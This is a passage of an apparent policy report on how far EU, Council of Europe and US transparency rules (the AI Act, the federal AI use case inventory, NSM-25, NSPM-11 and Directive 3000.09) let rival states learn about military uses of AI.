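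The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not explicitly cover the article on registration. But that article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are postponed, so in practice registration will probably be delayed too. For now, a rival state cannot rely on the Act for a full list even of Europe's civilian high-risk AI.

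### Whether model providers are exempt

The military exclusion refers to "AI systems", which the Act distinguishes from models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, for example by adding a user interface and a database. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers to common questions, keeps this distinction. It lists providers of general-purpose models among those with duties, and describes the military exemption as one for systems.

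These providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

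A company that offers a model on the general market therefore keeps its duties when an army becomes a customer. A model that a company trains for one defence ministry and never offers to anyone else is a harder case. Read literally, the exclusion for systems does not cover it. A government would reply that Article 2(3) also protects its powers over national security, and that such a private arrangement does not put a model on the market. The wording allows either view.

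The distinction between models and systems matches the one between capability and end use. Model providers must provide information about what a model can do and the tasks they intend it for, but not a list of what each customer does with it. European law therefore requires some evidence of capability even for models that armies use, while it exempts the military use.

### One model, three buyers

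Suppose a software company builds three systems on one general-purpose model. A public hospital buys one that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a police force buys one that rates how reliable evidence is, and a defence ministry buys one that ranks targets. The company sells each system to only one kind of buyer, and all three sales are after December 2027.

| Buyer | Technical file on the system | Registration | Who can read the entry |
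|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes, for regulators | Public section of the EU database | Anyone |
| Police force | Yes, for regulators | Non-public section, with fewer details | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Defence ministry | None under the Act | None | There is no entry |

The model's own documentation is the same in all three cases, because its maker wrote it before any of these sales.

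In the hospital example, the software company registers itself and the system. *Article 49*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires the hospital to register its use of the system because it is a public body. An outsider can then see what the system is for and who uses it. If the hospital used the same model only to draft letters to patients, that use would normally not be high-risk, and nobody would have to register it.

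The police system has a technical file too, but the company and the police register the system in a section of the database that the European Commission's *Article 49* describes as secure and non-public. Systems for migration, asylum and border control go there as well. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an annotated copy of the list, shows that their entries have fewer fields. Among other things, they omit the description of the data a system uses and how it works.

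Police forces lobbied for this secrecy. According to a document in *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, an informal group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board changed the Council's position on several points, including the duty to publish which AI systems police forces use.

A rival can read no more about the police system than about the defence ministry's, but someone outside the police force knows the police system exists and can ask for its file. The closed section therefore shows that governments can keep a use of AI secret without excluding it from the law's scope. They could have put defence systems in a similar national database open only to cleared officials. This would not directly reassure a rival, but it would give a government a complete record to draw on for a later disclosure. The database would also be an obvious target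 for spies, since it would gather in one place what is now scattered across many ministries.

The Act requires no record of a system that a company sells only to a defence ministry. If the company also sells the system to the police, it must prepare the full technical file. That file would describe the police task, however, and the ministry could still use the system for targeting without telling anyone. Vogiatzoglou expects many suppliers to have to choose between building one compliant system and building a second, exempt one. She doubts that separate national-security products will be profitable, and suspects that the exclusion may matter less in practice than governments hoped.

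Some companies already sell to both military and civilian customers. According to Besliu, the Spanish defence company Indra offers IndraMind, a system for automating critical operations in defence, and also markets it for civil infrastructure. If Indra sold the same version to an army and a power company, that version would have to comply with the Act. But its register entry might be hard to find, because high-risk systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead of the EU database.

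Providers can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. They must still register it, but under the 2026 amendments the entry no longer includes a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where they sell the system. A foreign analyst tracking a civilian product from one country to another would now have less information.

### The Council of Europe convention

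The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom and Turkey. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States and Canada took part in the negotiations.

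A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The convention excludes matters of national defence without this condition. UN resolutions on AI governance often exclude military uses in a similar way.

The condition on national security has some force. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so states remain liable under it if their security services use AI to violate someone's rights. Vogiatzoglou finds the newer treaty's exemption hard to justify for the same reason. Constantino and van der Linden note that a December 2023 draft would have exempted only "essential" national-security interests, a word the final text omits.

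Unlike the AI Act, the convention requires its members to report to each other periodically, through a joint conference, on how they apply it to public authorities and private companies. Such reports would be a good way to reassure other states, but they need not cover defence, and the most likely rivals would not be at the conference. Russia lost its membership of the Council of Europe in 2022, and China took no part in negotiating the convention.

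States that sign the convention are not bound by it until they ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. More ratifications would extend its protection for individuals but would not give a rival any more information about military AI, because the defence exclusion is the same for every state that joins.

### What a rival could learn about European military AI

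Neither the Act nor the convention requires a government to disclose any of the four uses that worry rivals most: nuclear command, autonomous target selection, decision support for commanders and offensive cyber operations. France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, could give AI a role in its launch procedures without having to produce any documents under the Act. This supports the central claim, but only with respect to what the laws themselves require.

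The AI Act may still help an analyst indirectly. A company that sells a high-risk civilian product will usually have to publish the product's instructions in the EU database. If the analyst learns from a tender or a trade fair that an army has bought the same product, the instructions could show what the software does and how an operator is meant to supervise it, but not whether the army follows them.

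Outsiders can learn more from public spending records and oversight reports. The European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI that adapts to military settings with little data. It has put another €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Besliu names companies involved in each, including Indra and the German sensor maker HENSOLDT. In 2021, the Dutch committee that oversees the intelligence services published a report on their automated tools for searching open sources.

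A rival could use such records to work out what European governments are trying to build. EU-GUARDIAN, for instance, appears defensive. But the fund covers only research and development, and no EU institution tracks what happens to a system after its project ends. The records do not show whether an army put the software into service, or how much an officer checks before acting on its advice.

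## The US public inventory of federal AI uses

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, but most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of what they use AI for. This AI use case inventory would in principle be more useful to a rival than the EU's technical files, because each entry describes an end use rather than a product. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't contribute to it, and other agencies leave out AI in any national security system, a legal category that includes weapons, military command and classified networks.

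### Where the inventory comes from

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020. Congress made them a statutory requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells agencies what to report. Compliance was poor at first. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found nearly half of federal agencies had published no inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning.

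OMB's memo M-24-10, issued under President Biden in 2024, set safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the second Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo keeps the inventory and merges the separate rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects and train the staff who use them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some cases.

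*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. That advocacy led first to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. As in Europe and Canada, the intended readers are domestic.

### What agencies report and publish

For the 2025 inventory, agencies sent their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and had to publish them by 28 January 2026. They could report collectively on 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code. Every other use needed its own entry, whether the agency was developing, testing or using the system, or had just retired it.

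OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists up to 23 fields for an entry, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor, the data behind it and any demographic variables it uses. For high-impact systems already in service, agencies answer nine more questions, including whether someone independent has reviewed the system, whether its operators have enough training to interpret its output, and whether it has a fail-safe, but no field covers its error rate.

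The public inventory can be shorter than the one OMB receives. Agencies may withhold a whole entry if the law protects it from disclosure, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. They may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

Some entries concern sensitive work. The Justice Department has listed machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, lists two tools that search for job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. The inventory shows what such tools are for and whether the agency considers them high-impact, but not how often they are wrong or staff overrule them.

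The FBI tools also show how much depends on an agency's own judgement. They were among 32 uses that agencies moved to a lower risk category between 2024 and 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the news site FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell" when a system informs a human. A rival state would want to know whether an army's officers or its targeting software made the decisions, and that would be no easier to tell.

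### What counts as a national security system

A computer-security statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), defines a national security system as any information system, including a telecommunications system, that meets at least one of six criteria. The definition applies whether an agency runs the system or a contractor runs it on the agency's behalf. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003) turned the criteria into a checklist for NIST, the government's standards institute. The last column of the table matches the criteria to the four uses that worry rivals most.

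| Criterion | What it includes | Uses that would worry a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities | Everything intelligence agencies may do under a 1981 presidential order | Spying on foreign networks before a cyberattack |
| Cryptologic activities related to national security | Intercepting foreign signals and securing US ones | The same |
| Command and control of military forces | A commander's planning and direction of assigned forces | Nuclear command; decision support |
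| Equipment that is an integral part of a weapon | Conventional, nuclear, biological, chemical and network-attack weapons | Autonomous target selection; offensive cyber operations |
| Systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions | Anything a mission depends on, except routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software | Missile warning; decision support |
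| Classified systems | Systems that agencies must always protect under the rules for classified information | Any of the four |

All four uses therefore fall within the definition, which is strong evidence for half of the central claim, that the inventory leaves them out. But the definition also covers a lot of harmless software. An assistant that only drafts memos becomes exempt if it runs on a classified network. The exception for routine administration doesn't change this, because it applies only to the fifth criterion. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, observes that national security agencies do most of their work in classified settings, so the sixth criterion alone probably exempts much of their AI.

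### Two exemptions, by agency and by system

The first exemption covers whole organisations. The Defense Department and the members of the intelligence community file no inventory, even for routine uses of AI such as scheduling dental appointments. Some of those members, such as the State Department's intelligence bureau, are part of civilian departments.

The second exemption in M-25-21 covers any AI that forms part of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. Such systems are also found outside the military. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), part of a separate set of rules for the exempt systems, names the secretaries of energy, state, treasury and commerce among the officials it covers. The NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator, includes Barker's checklist for identifying national security systems in its list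 of security guidance, *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

An ordinary system can become a national security system without any change to its software. Suppose the civilian weather service lists an AI model that forecasts fog at sea. The navy begins to rely on it for submarine-hunting patrols, and the officer in charge decides that it is critical to the mission. Under Barker's guideline, the officer must notify the agency that owns the model, which then treats it as a national security system. If the agency agrees, the model drops out of the next inventory. If it disagrees, either side can take the dispute to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which issues security rules for such systems. The model becomes an ordinary system again when the mission ends. If the weather service ran a separate copy only for public forecasts, it would still have to list that copy.

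| Example | Does OMB receive an entry? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' hospital software that flags suicide risk | Yes | The entry |
| Police software with legally protected details | Yes | A partial entry, or none |
| The fog model, once critical to a naval mission | No, because of the system | Nothing |
| Defense Department payroll software | No, because of the agency | Nothing |
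| Defense Department targeting software | No, for both reasons | Nothing |

If Congress abolished only the agency exemption, the Defense Department would have to list its payroll software, but its targeting software would stay off the list. Ending the Pentagon's blanket exemption, as critics want, would therefore reduce military secrecy only slightly and give a rival none of the information it most wants.

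### How much of the government's AI the inventory covers

Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter's Brookings study puts the increase over 2024 at 69 percent and counts five times as many uses as in 2023. Government Executive puts the increase over 2024 at 105 percent because it uses a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings' figures imply about 2,130.

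Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began including research and development. NASA said its actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the government's total would have grown by about 50 percent. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still in development or on trial.

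The inventory has 445 high-impact uses, about 12 percent of the total, and most of them belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Justice Department lists 170 law enforcement uses and the Department of Homeland Security lists 86, together 7 percent of all entries. The public can see a fair amount of the AI that affects people inside the United States, but Brookings found that the entries for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in service lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

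The inventory excludes, by design, all four uses that worry rivals. Nobody outside the government can say what share of all sensitive uses it covers, because the Defense Department does not publish a total. Spending gives a rough idea of the gap. The inventory has thousands of entries but leaves out the Defense Department, the biggest federal buyer of AI. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* cites an earlier analysis that found federal AI spending was concentrated in that department.

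### The Defense Department's own list

In late 2024 the Defense Department explained its position in the two-page *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*. It noted that the Advancing American AI Act exempts the department from the inventory, but promised to identify its AI uses that could affect rights or safety and to make each one comply fully with M-24-10's risk practices. It had granted no waivers from those practices and had no plans to grant any. It was also building an internal inventory similar to those at other agencies.

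The department did not offer to publish that inventory, or specify which parts it would have to keep secret. It cited its ethical principles, a toolkit for responsible AI and free software for testing AI systems as evidence of its openness. A rival can learn from these which standards the department has set itself, but not which systems meet them.

Still, the government could draw on the internal list later if it ever wanted to reassure a rival about, for example, AI in missile warning. Outsiders cannot easily judge how complete the list is or whether the department still maintains it. OMB rescinded M-24-10 a few months after the statement.

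The Defense Department still has a small duty to report publicly, because OMB exempts only the intelligence community from reporting waivers. If the department waives a safeguard for a high-impact system outside the national-security category, such as hospital software, it should publish a summary. It has no such duty for weapons and command systems, which M-25-21 does not cover.

### The argument over the exemptions

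In December 2023, when M-24-10 was still a draft, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticised the exemptions in Just Security. In *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, they objected to a "two-tiered approach" that essentially exempted the national security apparatus, including large parts of the FBI and Homeland Security. They expected separate rules to protect people less. Homeland Security already used secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer inspection, and the FBI had worked with the Defense Department on tools to identify people in footage from street cameras and drones. Patel and Toomey wanted an independent oversight body and the same basic standards for every agency, with narrow and public modifications where security strictly required them.

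Their examples are mostly about people in the United States, and a foreign military has little reason to care how an American airport scores its passengers. Both concerns apply to the use of force, which a follow-up article, Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, includes among the high-risk uses that the exemptions could hide. The article accepts that some aspects of these systems should stay secret. The remedy, public modifications instead of blanket exemptions, would also help a rival, since it would at least show which rules the government has relaxed.

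Officials' stated reasons for the system exemption mainly concern which agencies have authority over which systems. Congress wrote the definition the exemption relies on in 2002 to settle who sets computer-security standards. NIST wrote them for ordinary systems, while the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had authority over military and classified ones. A House committee described this as the long-standing treatment of such systems. OMB now uses the same boundary to decide what the public may know about AI. That is a different question, because a system can need special protection against hackers even if its existence is not secret.

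Some questions on the inventory form provide a better argument for secrecy. If the Defense Department named the vendor of a targeting system, an enemy would know whom to hack, and if it described the training data, the enemy could look for conditions that the data didn't cover. But saying whether a system has a fail-safe or whether its operators have enough training, which the form also asks for, would give away much less. The department could answer those questions for broad classes of system without naming any product. A rival would still want proof, and the gaps in the civilian entries suggest that agencies would not answer reliably even if Congress required them to.

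### What a foreign analyst could infer

An analyst can learn little about American intentions in a war from these entries alone, as with any list of civilian uses, but can learn which commercial products the government trusts. An OMB official said in 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, to at least 10,000 employees. The analyst could reasonably guess that military staff use similar products, but could not learn from the inventory which tasks they use them for.

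Contract records are a better source on the military than the inventory. Brookings' earlier spending analysis found a shift from short experimental AI contracts to multiyear ones, probably because agencies were moving from trials to regular use. An analyst could follow that trend at the Defense Department without the inventory.

An analyst could also compare two years' lists and look for uses that vanished without a retirement notice. An agency that stops using a system must list it as retired for one year, but it may remove the entry if the system becomes part of a national security system. Agencies must also count the waivers they grant for entries withheld from the public list, so a published count can show that a hidden entry exists.

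A use can disappear from the inventory for many innocent reasons, so a missing entry is weak evidence of secrecy. The agency may have renamed the system, moved it to the collective list or decided that it was exempt research. Many entries also lack a permanent identification number. When Wirtschafter matched the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, she could pair only a little over 1,000 uses, about half of the 2024 total. Few of the rest are likely to have become military secrets.

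## The US rules for AI in national security systems

An AI system excluded from the public inventory because it serves intelligence, weapons or military command is still subject to rules. President Biden issued government-wide rules for these systems in October 2024, and President Trump withdrew them in June 2026. Autonomous weapons have had a separate policy since 2012. Foreign governments can read many of these rules but can learn much less about the systems they cover.

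### Biden's memorandum and framework

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told agencies to make more use of AI while protecting privacy, civil liberties and safety, and made a stable international framework for governing AI one of his three objectives. A classified annex dealt with more sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

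The White House set out the detailed rules in a public framework for carrying out the memo. The framework applied to any AI that was part of a national security system. OMB's memo M-24-10 applied to other federal AI, so in principle every federal use came under one document or the other.

The framework banned nine kinds of AI use, mostly to protect individuals. For example, agencies could not track people solely for exercising constitutional rights or infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. Two bans mattered more to foreign militaries. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" meant the ban also covered the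 warnings and advice a president receives before deciding, when a false alarm could influence the decision.

A second list covered high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue only with safeguards. It included labelling someone a suspected terrorist, handling materials that could become chemical or biological weapons, and deploying malicious software that uses AI to rewrite its own code or spread without human oversight. Before using AI for these purposes, an agency had to test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators not to rely on it too heavily. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

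A rival could therefore read some American rules on nuclear command, cyber operations and one part of targeting. For autonomous weapons, the framework referred readers to the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The framework was close to what supporters of openness recommend, since it disclosed the rules and the kinds of task but no performance data.

Most of the evidence about whether agencies followed the rules went only to officials. Every year, each agency had to send the president's national security adviser a list of its high-impact AI uses, with their purposes and risks, but it did not have to publish the list. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would seriously impede critical operations. Details of each waiver went to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The public was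 to get a yearly count of all waivers and of those still active. Oversight staff were to record misuse and accidents internally and write a yearly report, whose public version could omit anything classified.

Publishing only the number of waivers might even make a rival more nervous. If the Defense Department's total rose from 5 to 40 (invented figures) during a crisis, a rival couldn't tell whether the new waivers were for cyber weapons or for software that screens recruits, and a cautious government would probably assume cyber weapons.

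### What Trump's memorandum changed

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. In it, he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay". The memo also rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework.

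The repeal took effect at once, but Trump gave officials 90 days to write the replacement rules. In the meantime, AI in national security systems had no public, government-wide rulebook, although statutes and departments' own policies remained in force. The repeal also removed the framework's ban on taking humans out of nuclear decisions. That is weak evidence of a plan to automate launches, because Trump withdrew the whole framework and did not single out the ban. Still, any rival state that had taken some comfort from the ban could no longer cite it.

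Three of the memo's products were due by 3 September 2026.

The memo requires OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to write a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy should match OMB's M-25-21, the current rules for ordinary agencies, "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 requires a public inventory, so the new policy could in theory create one for national security systems too, but an internal list like the one in Biden's framework is more likely. The memo does not require officials to publish the policy or agencies' reports under it.

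A classified annex is to address "sensitive national security issues". Outsiders cannot tell whether it contains strict limits on AI in nuclear command or none. Biden's earlier memo also had a classified annex.

The secretary of defence, whom the Trump administration calls the secretary of war, must revise Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and then review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

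By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, neither the governance policy nor a revised directive appeared to be public. The latest public version of the directive was still the one from January 2023. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have issued new rules without releasing them. The lack of a public trace is not evidence either way about the annex, because a classified document would not leave one.

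Two more documents were due in early October: a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing AI. Under the memo, White House officials review both before publication, so some of this material may still become public. A public document on test methods would be close to what the CNAS report proposed.

NSPM-11 also sets new terms for AI suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memo's policies, even if they are only subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memo followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic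 over limits on military use.

The supplier terms reduce what a rival can learn from companies' published policies. A foreign analyst might once have taken a company's ban on using its model in autonomous weapons as modest evidence about how an army that bought the model would use it. Now the analyst has to consider that the army's contract may remove the ban.

| What a rival might look for | NSM-25 and its framework, 2024–2026 | NSPM-11, as of December 2026 |
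|---|---|---|
| Rules | Public lists of banned and high-impact uses; a classified annex | A public memo with general policies; no public governance policy; a classified annex |
| Lists of uses | Extra banned or high-impact categories published, except classified ones; actual uses reported internally | None in the memo; the governance policy may require an internal or public list |
| Waivers | A yearly public count; details internal | Exceptions for suppliers reported internally; waivers of safeguards left to the governance policy |
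| Incidents | Records internal; a yearly oversight report, public where secrecy allowed | Left to the governance policy |

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" in its list of terms, but none of its public orders uses the phrase.

Criticism of the memo in the United States has focused on Americans' rights. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. In Shanghai, Fudan University published *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) less than three weeks after the signing. It described the memo as an instruction to the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. American officials wrote the memo for their own agencies, but Chinese readers could learn from it that Biden's safeguards were gone and that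 the government wanted faster adoption.

In the memo, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign "AI applications and uses", foreign AI policies, and the chips, data and models behind them. American intelligence agencies evidently want to know what rivals do with AI, which fits the central claim. But the order lists uses alongside hardware and models without ranking them, so it does not show that uses matter most.

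### Directive 3000.09 and what it reveals

The Pentagon has published a detailed rule on autonomous weapons, one of the four uses that worry rivals. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced a 2012 version, and its first page marks it as cleared for public release. It is the best counterexample to the central claim, though the claim still holds in its narrow form because the directive is an internal order to the armed forces, not a transparency law. Rivals can therefore read something about American autonomous weapons despite the exemptions.

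The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

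The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces put it into service, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research among the officials who decide. They look at test results, the operators' training and how quickly engineers can reprogram the weapon if it doesn't behave as intended. An approved weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially.

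The rules produce some fine distinctions, as these examples show.

| Example | Does the directive apply? | Do senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that an operator sends against one particular column of tanks | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that searches for any tank of a certain model | Yes, as autonomous | Yes, twice |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Yes, as autonomous | No, because it is supervised local defence |
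| Planning software that ranks targets for a commander | Probably not, if it is not part of a weapon | No |
| AI that breaks into an enemy's computer network | No | No |

A rival watching the tank-hunting weapons from outside might not be able to tell them apart, because the difference is in the software and the operator's instructions. The rival can at least learn from the published definition how American officials distinguish between them.

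The last two rows show a large gap. The directive expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so it reveals nothing about the use that rivals can learn least about by other means. It can cover target-ranking software built into a weapon, but it seems not to cover stand-alone planning tools. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update, but also sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a serious gap.

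The directive also leaves "appropriate" undefined. It does not require a human to approve each attack, and on a natural reading a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter. A Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, and an autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, does not need an operator once activated.

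A rival state has good reason to believe the Pentagon's published rule on autonomous weapons over an official's assurances. The rule openly allows these weapons, which is not very reassuring, but a government that wanted only to look harmless would have promised human approval for every strike. The rule also assigns specific duties to named offices, and Congress has since written laws that refer to it, so ignoring it would cause more trouble inside the government than breaking a general promise. A foreign government still has no way to confirm that the reviews the rule requires take place.

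### Which weapons have been through review

The Pentagon does not disclose which weapons it has reviewed. It was more open in March 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that, after the new version of Directive 3000.09 took effect, officials repeatedly refused to discuss any particular weapon and gave no explicit reason. Michael Horowitz, who had co-written the CNAS report on confidence-building measures and by then ran the Pentagon office that receives review requests, also refused.

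In 2019 the department could give a reassuring fact in one sentence without helping an enemy attack anything. When it later stopped answering, a rival could reasonably suspect that some weapons were now under review. A senior official came close to confirming this in August 2023, telling DefenseScoop that the process had started but was not unclassified.

There are two respectable reasons for the silence. If the Pentagon named a weapon under review, an enemy would learn years in advance that a programme existed and roughly what it was for. If it denied reviewing some weapons but refused to comment on others, the refusals would identify the secret ones, a problem it avoids by refusing to comment on any. Neither reason rules out publishing a yearly total, although a small total could reveal something.

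The directive also allows the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews for "urgent military need". A rival would most want to know about these waivers during a crisis, when such needs arise. Until recently, nobody had to report them even to Congress. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for 2026, now requires the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reasons for the waiver and its expected length.

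The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can move details to a classified annex. Unclassified notices aren't always published, so a rival might never see it. However, a member of Congress could mention an unclassified notice in a hearing more easily than a classified one, and even a vague reference would reveal that the Pentagon had skipped its own review.

### The defence bill for 2027

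The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to turn much of the directive into law through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. It finished its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) links senators' interest to unease over the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy. In the draft, the committee also supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them.

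The proposed law would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and return it to manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it used to select targets. The existing review process would become a statutory duty, so a later secretary of defence could not simply rewrite it.

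The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which engineers could learn from and Congress could request. A rival would benefit only if someone released part of it. For example, if a drone attacked the wrong ship, earlier records of the same fault would be more persuasive evidence that the attack was an accident than a record written afterwards. But the repository would also show an enemy how to make American weapons fail, so the Pentagon would have a strong case for keeping most of it secret.

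The draft bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. A statute would be a stronger signal than the rule in Biden's framework, because repealing a statute would take a public vote in Congress, while Trump could cancel that rule with a signature. But the draft would cover less than the framework's rule, which extended to actions that inform a president's decision. The draft deals with the decision itself and would not clearly stop an automated warning system from misleading the person who decides. The committee also left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June.

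The committee wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds. Both facts are in public documents, so a foreign reader might trust the promised tests less.

The House version tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the department more discretion. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had only cleared committee. Congress was still working on the act in early December, so none of the provisions on autonomous weapons was yet law. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026) reported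 that members were considering export rules for the act as of 3 December.

The Pentagon has been quite open about its plans to field more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a leaked memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. A rival can follow the scale and timetable of the expansion fairly well from speeches and leaks, but it still cannot learn which of the weapons have passed review.

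### Deeks on the double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why classified AI escapes the ordinary checks on government. Classification hides national security work from the public, and machine learning hides much of a system's reasoning even from the officials cleared to use it.

Secrecy and technical complexity weaken each of the usual checks on AI in national security systems. Courts seldom hear challenges to secret programmes, partly because the people affected don't know about them. Congressional committees can receive classified briefings but may lack the technical staff to question what they are told. Agency lawyers and inspectors general have better access, but a lawyer who asks why a system identified a building as an enemy headquarters may get an answer that nobody can test.

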